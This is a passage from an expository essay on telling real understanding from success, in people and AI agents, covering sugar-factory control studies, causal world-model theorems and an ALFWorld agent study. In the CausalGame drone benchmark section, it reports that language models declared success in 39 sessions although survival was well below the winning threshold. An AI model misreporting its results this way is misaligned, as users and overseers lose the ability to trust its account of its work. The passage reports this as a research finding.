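Workers were counted in hundreds and production in thousands of tons, both on a scale from 1 to 12. If production was 6,000 tons and the manager employed 900 workers, the next production figure was 12,000 tons. On about two thirds of turns, the program also raised or lowered the result by 1,000 tons at random.

Afterwards, participants answered written questions in which they predicted the factory's next production from its current production and the next number of workers. Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering the questions. Spoken instructions about how the factory worked improved their answers but did not make them better at running it. People who controlled the factory well tended to score worse on the questions. Nine of ten correlations between the two scores were negative, though only one of the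 ten was statistically significant by itself.

Some psychologists concluded that people have two separate ways of learning, one of which produces knowledge they can't put into words. But running the factory may require less knowledge than answering the questions. A manager who usually sees production between 7,000 and 11,000 tons can memorise a good response to each level in that range without learning what would happen at 2,000 tons.

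Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, describe two experiments that support this explanation. In one, people did better on questions about the target they had practised with and about situations from their own session. When they saw a situation they had handled correctly before, they gave the same response 57% of the time. In the other, people did no better than chance on new situations, which suggests that they had learned specific responses rather than a general rule.

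*Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) adds that good managers see less of the factory's behaviour because they spend most of their time near the target. In its first experiment, with 38 students, those who were on target more often in the second half had seen fewer different transitions (a correlation of −0.40). Those who had seen more transitions answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students got 56% of the questions right when they had seen the transition they were asked about, and 39% when they hadn't.

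However, the results of a second experiment only partly agreed. People whose target kept changing saw more transitions than people with a fixed target, but they answered fewer questions correctly. Wider experience doesn't always lead to better predictions, perhaps because people also have to remember what they have seen.

People's ability to explain the system also lagged behind their ability to control it. Dienes and Berry describe a study in which learners gave full instructions for the task after every ten turns, and newcomers tried to follow transcripts of them. The instructions began to help newcomers only about four rounds after the learners' own performance had improved. An examiner who asked for an explanation earlier would have underestimated what the learners could do.

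### Defining a rule without applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which language models define a concept correctly but can't apply it. With the adder, a model might state that an XOR gate gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, then answer that P is 1 when A and B are both 1.

A person who can define a logic gate can usually work out its output, so teachers can learn a lot from a definition. A definition is weaker evidence about a language model, which may have read it thousands of times. One wrong answer about a gate's output may be only a slip, so an examiner should ask about all four input combinations several times, in different words. If the model defines an XOR gate correctly but keeps treating it as an AND gate, the definition isn't guiding its answers.

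### Training agents on the wrong predictions

Some developers train AI agents to predict what they will see after each action, hoping that better predictions will lead to better decisions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any benefit from this training comes from the predictions themselves.

They used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. One copy earned rewards for predictions that resembled what really happened next. A second earned them for resembling an observation from some other point in the training data. A third received rewards at random. The researchers then measured how often each copy predicted correctly and how often it finished a chore, first with a list of the permitted actions and then without one:

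| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 64 attempts | Success in one attempt, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% | 84% | 9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27% | 35% | 83% | 15% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 30% | 87% | 14% |

With the list, the first two copies succeeded almost equally often, although one predicted correctly more than twice as often as the other. The copy trained on true observations had the highest success rate in a single attempt, but without the list it did worse than the other two trained copies.

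Much of the improvement seems to have come from better habits. Before training, the model's commands failed on 63% of its steps, and it spent 25% of its steps going round in circles. After training with any of the three kinds of reward, those figures fell to 14–20% and 2–3%. The trained models also considered alternative actions more often. For example, when the copy trained on mismatched observations had to heat an apple, it reasoned that the microwave in front of it wouldn't work and considered the stove, then tried the microwave anyway and succeeded.

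That copy may have known more than its low prediction score indicates. Its training rewarded it for describing the wrong outcome, so it may have learned to write false predictions while keeping some knowledge of what its actions do. The experiment clearly shows that a system can succeed despite a low prediction score, but it is less clear that this copy succeeded without much knowledge of what its actions do.

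The result also comes from a single small model. ScienceWorld, a second text game, showed a similar pattern, but no copy succeeded in more than 2% of single attempts. Che and colleagues cite a study of Rubik's cubes that suggests otherwise. In that study, models whose internal activity revealed the state of the cube more accurately gained more from later training. The difference may be that an agent in a kitchen can often recover from a wrong expectation by trying something else, while recovery is harder with a cube.

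In the strategy-game study, too, the best forecaster among the four advisers gave advice that slightly lowered the player's average score, though the difference could have been due to chance.

### When success requires a causal model

There are also mathematical reasons to expect a link between success and knowledge, at least for agents that succeed in a wide enough range of situations. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved such a result under these assumptions:

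- The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, connected by a causal graph that includes every common cause. The agent may be able to see only some of them.
- The agent makes one decision, and a known utility function scores the outcome. The decision doesn't change any part of the environment that affects the score. (A weather forecast meets this condition, because it doesn't change the weather.)
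- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so some changes to the environment would alter it.
- The agent does well after every change in a very large set. Each change can fix or remap the values of any variable without regard to the others, and changes can occur in random mixtures. The agent knows which change has occurred.

If the agent always makes the best possible decision, its decisions are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the score in almost all such environments. If its average score is slightly below the best possible, its decisions identify an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

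The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent gets a point for guessing Y correctly without seeing the adder. All input combinations are equally likely. The examiner tells the agent that somebody will force G to 1 with probability q, and to 0 otherwise. When G is 0, Y equals H, which is 1 a quarter of the time. The probability that Y is 1 is therefore

q + (1 − q)/4

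which passes 1/2 when q passes 1/3. An agent with the right model switches its guess from 0 to 1 at that point. An agent that ignores H would switch at 1/2, and so would one with an XOR gate at Y. The examiner can thus learn how the agent treats H without asking about it. The adder has no randomness in its rules, so it may be one of the rare exceptions to the theorem, but the method works in this case.

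Richens and Everitt proved that the agent has "learned a causal model" in the narrow sense that somebody else could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The agent may be unable to state the model or use it to answer prediction questions. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works, so it would apply even to a huge lookup table with the right decision for every change.

The assumption about decisions is also restrictive, since most agents act to change something. Richens and Everitt expected that later work could remove it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper that extends the result to decisions whose effects do influence the score.

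### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see all of them and get from any state to any other. The agent doesn't choose its actions at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences, and for every goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

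An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability p that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer asks the agent to bet either that the action will work at most k times in a series of attempts or that it will work more than k times, and again looks for a switch in the agent's choice. For example, if an action works half the time and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the observer can estimate the action's probability of working to within 0.24 using sequences of up to 11 steps. With 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07.

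Richens and colleagues proved, however, that even a perfect agent can reveal nothing about the probabilities if it optimises only for the next step, because it needs only to identify the best action. The sugar factory managers were in a similar position when they had memorised a good response to each situation.

Pursuing new goals also takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. If several variables change within the same step, an agent can reach all its goals without knowing which of them affects which. For example, an agent that controls only A and B, and always waits for the adder to settle, doesn't need to know whether the gate at Y is OR or XOR. It would need to know which gate it is if somebody else might force G to 1.

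Later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment, and requires them to master fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces good performance on every goal with good average performance on a set of test bets. When the agent can see the whole environment, its choices then reveal approximately what each action does. Those choices generally don't reveal what would have happened after a different action, so an agent could choose perfectly without knowing whether a treated patient who died would have survived untreated.

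These theorems don't conflict with the ALFWorld results. The trained agents failed most of their single attempts, so they were far from mastering every goal, and nobody tested them after a wide range of changes to the kitchen. Nayebi also stresses that no such theorem shows that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

### What an observer can't work out

An examiner rarely sees an agent in more than a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what an observer can infer from behaviour in only one. They assumed the agent has a causal model, always chooses what it expects to work best, and knows exactly what each decision would lead to in that environment.

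Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. It knows the effect of each treatment on its usual patients. A hospital then wants to use it for people who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. At least two causal models fit everything the AI has done and seen so far, but they imply different treatments are best for the new patients, so nobody can tell from its record which treatment it will choose.

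A record of the agent's past behaviour is sometimes enough to rule out a choice, especially if the change produces a situation that was already common. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, no such record can rule out anything.

This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which assumes that an observer knows what the agent would do after every change in a very large set. Bellot and colleagues show how much less an observer can infer after seeing the agent in only one situation or a few. A high score on one set of goals is therefore weak evidence about an agent's causal model, for much the same reason that a high score on predictions about an undisturbed system is weak evidence.

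### Experiments without an explanation

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined a goal test with an explanation test. A language model designs drones by dividing protection among seven parts, such as the engine, the wings and the antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches to see what happens. It then submits a final design and a short report explaining its choice. The researchers test the design on 1,000 drones.

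The model sees damage only on the drones that return. In some of the 14 scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that attract the enemy, so most survivors have broken antennas. Protecting the antenna better gets more drones shot down, even though it seems like the natural fix. The best design leaves the antenna unprotected so that bad weather breaks it early. In other scenarios, drones at low altitude fail more often because of hidden electromagnetic interference, not because of the altitude itself.

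None of the 30 models reasoned reliably about causes. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, brought back 68% of its drones, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs. MBZUAI, a university that led the study, reports in *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) that simple rules without a language model brought back 49–53%. The five models with the best reports scored near the maximum for designing experiments and using data, but near the minimum for causal reasoning.

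Reports earned credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions, and these scores stayed near zero even when the design was good enough to win. Most of the winning designs seem to have come from trial and error. Models also moved away from good designs they had already found, and in 39 sessions they declared success although survival was well below the winning threshold.

Part of the difficulty came from the misleading sample. When the researchers gave the models a balanced sample, survival rose by about 9 percentage points for models that could experiment. The reports may also understate some models' understanding, since a model could use the right cause in its design without mentioning it. Still, causal reasoning was the only part of the report score that predicted whether a design's success in the experiments would carry over to the final test. Newer models may do better on both survival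 and the reports.

A few prediction questions could help to distinguish knowledge from luck here. An examiner could ask how survival would change if the antenna got more protection and nothing else changed, and then how it would change if the enemy couldn't detect its signals. A model that had found the cause should predict lower survival in the first case but not in the second, while one that had reached the right design by chance would have no particular reason to give different answers.
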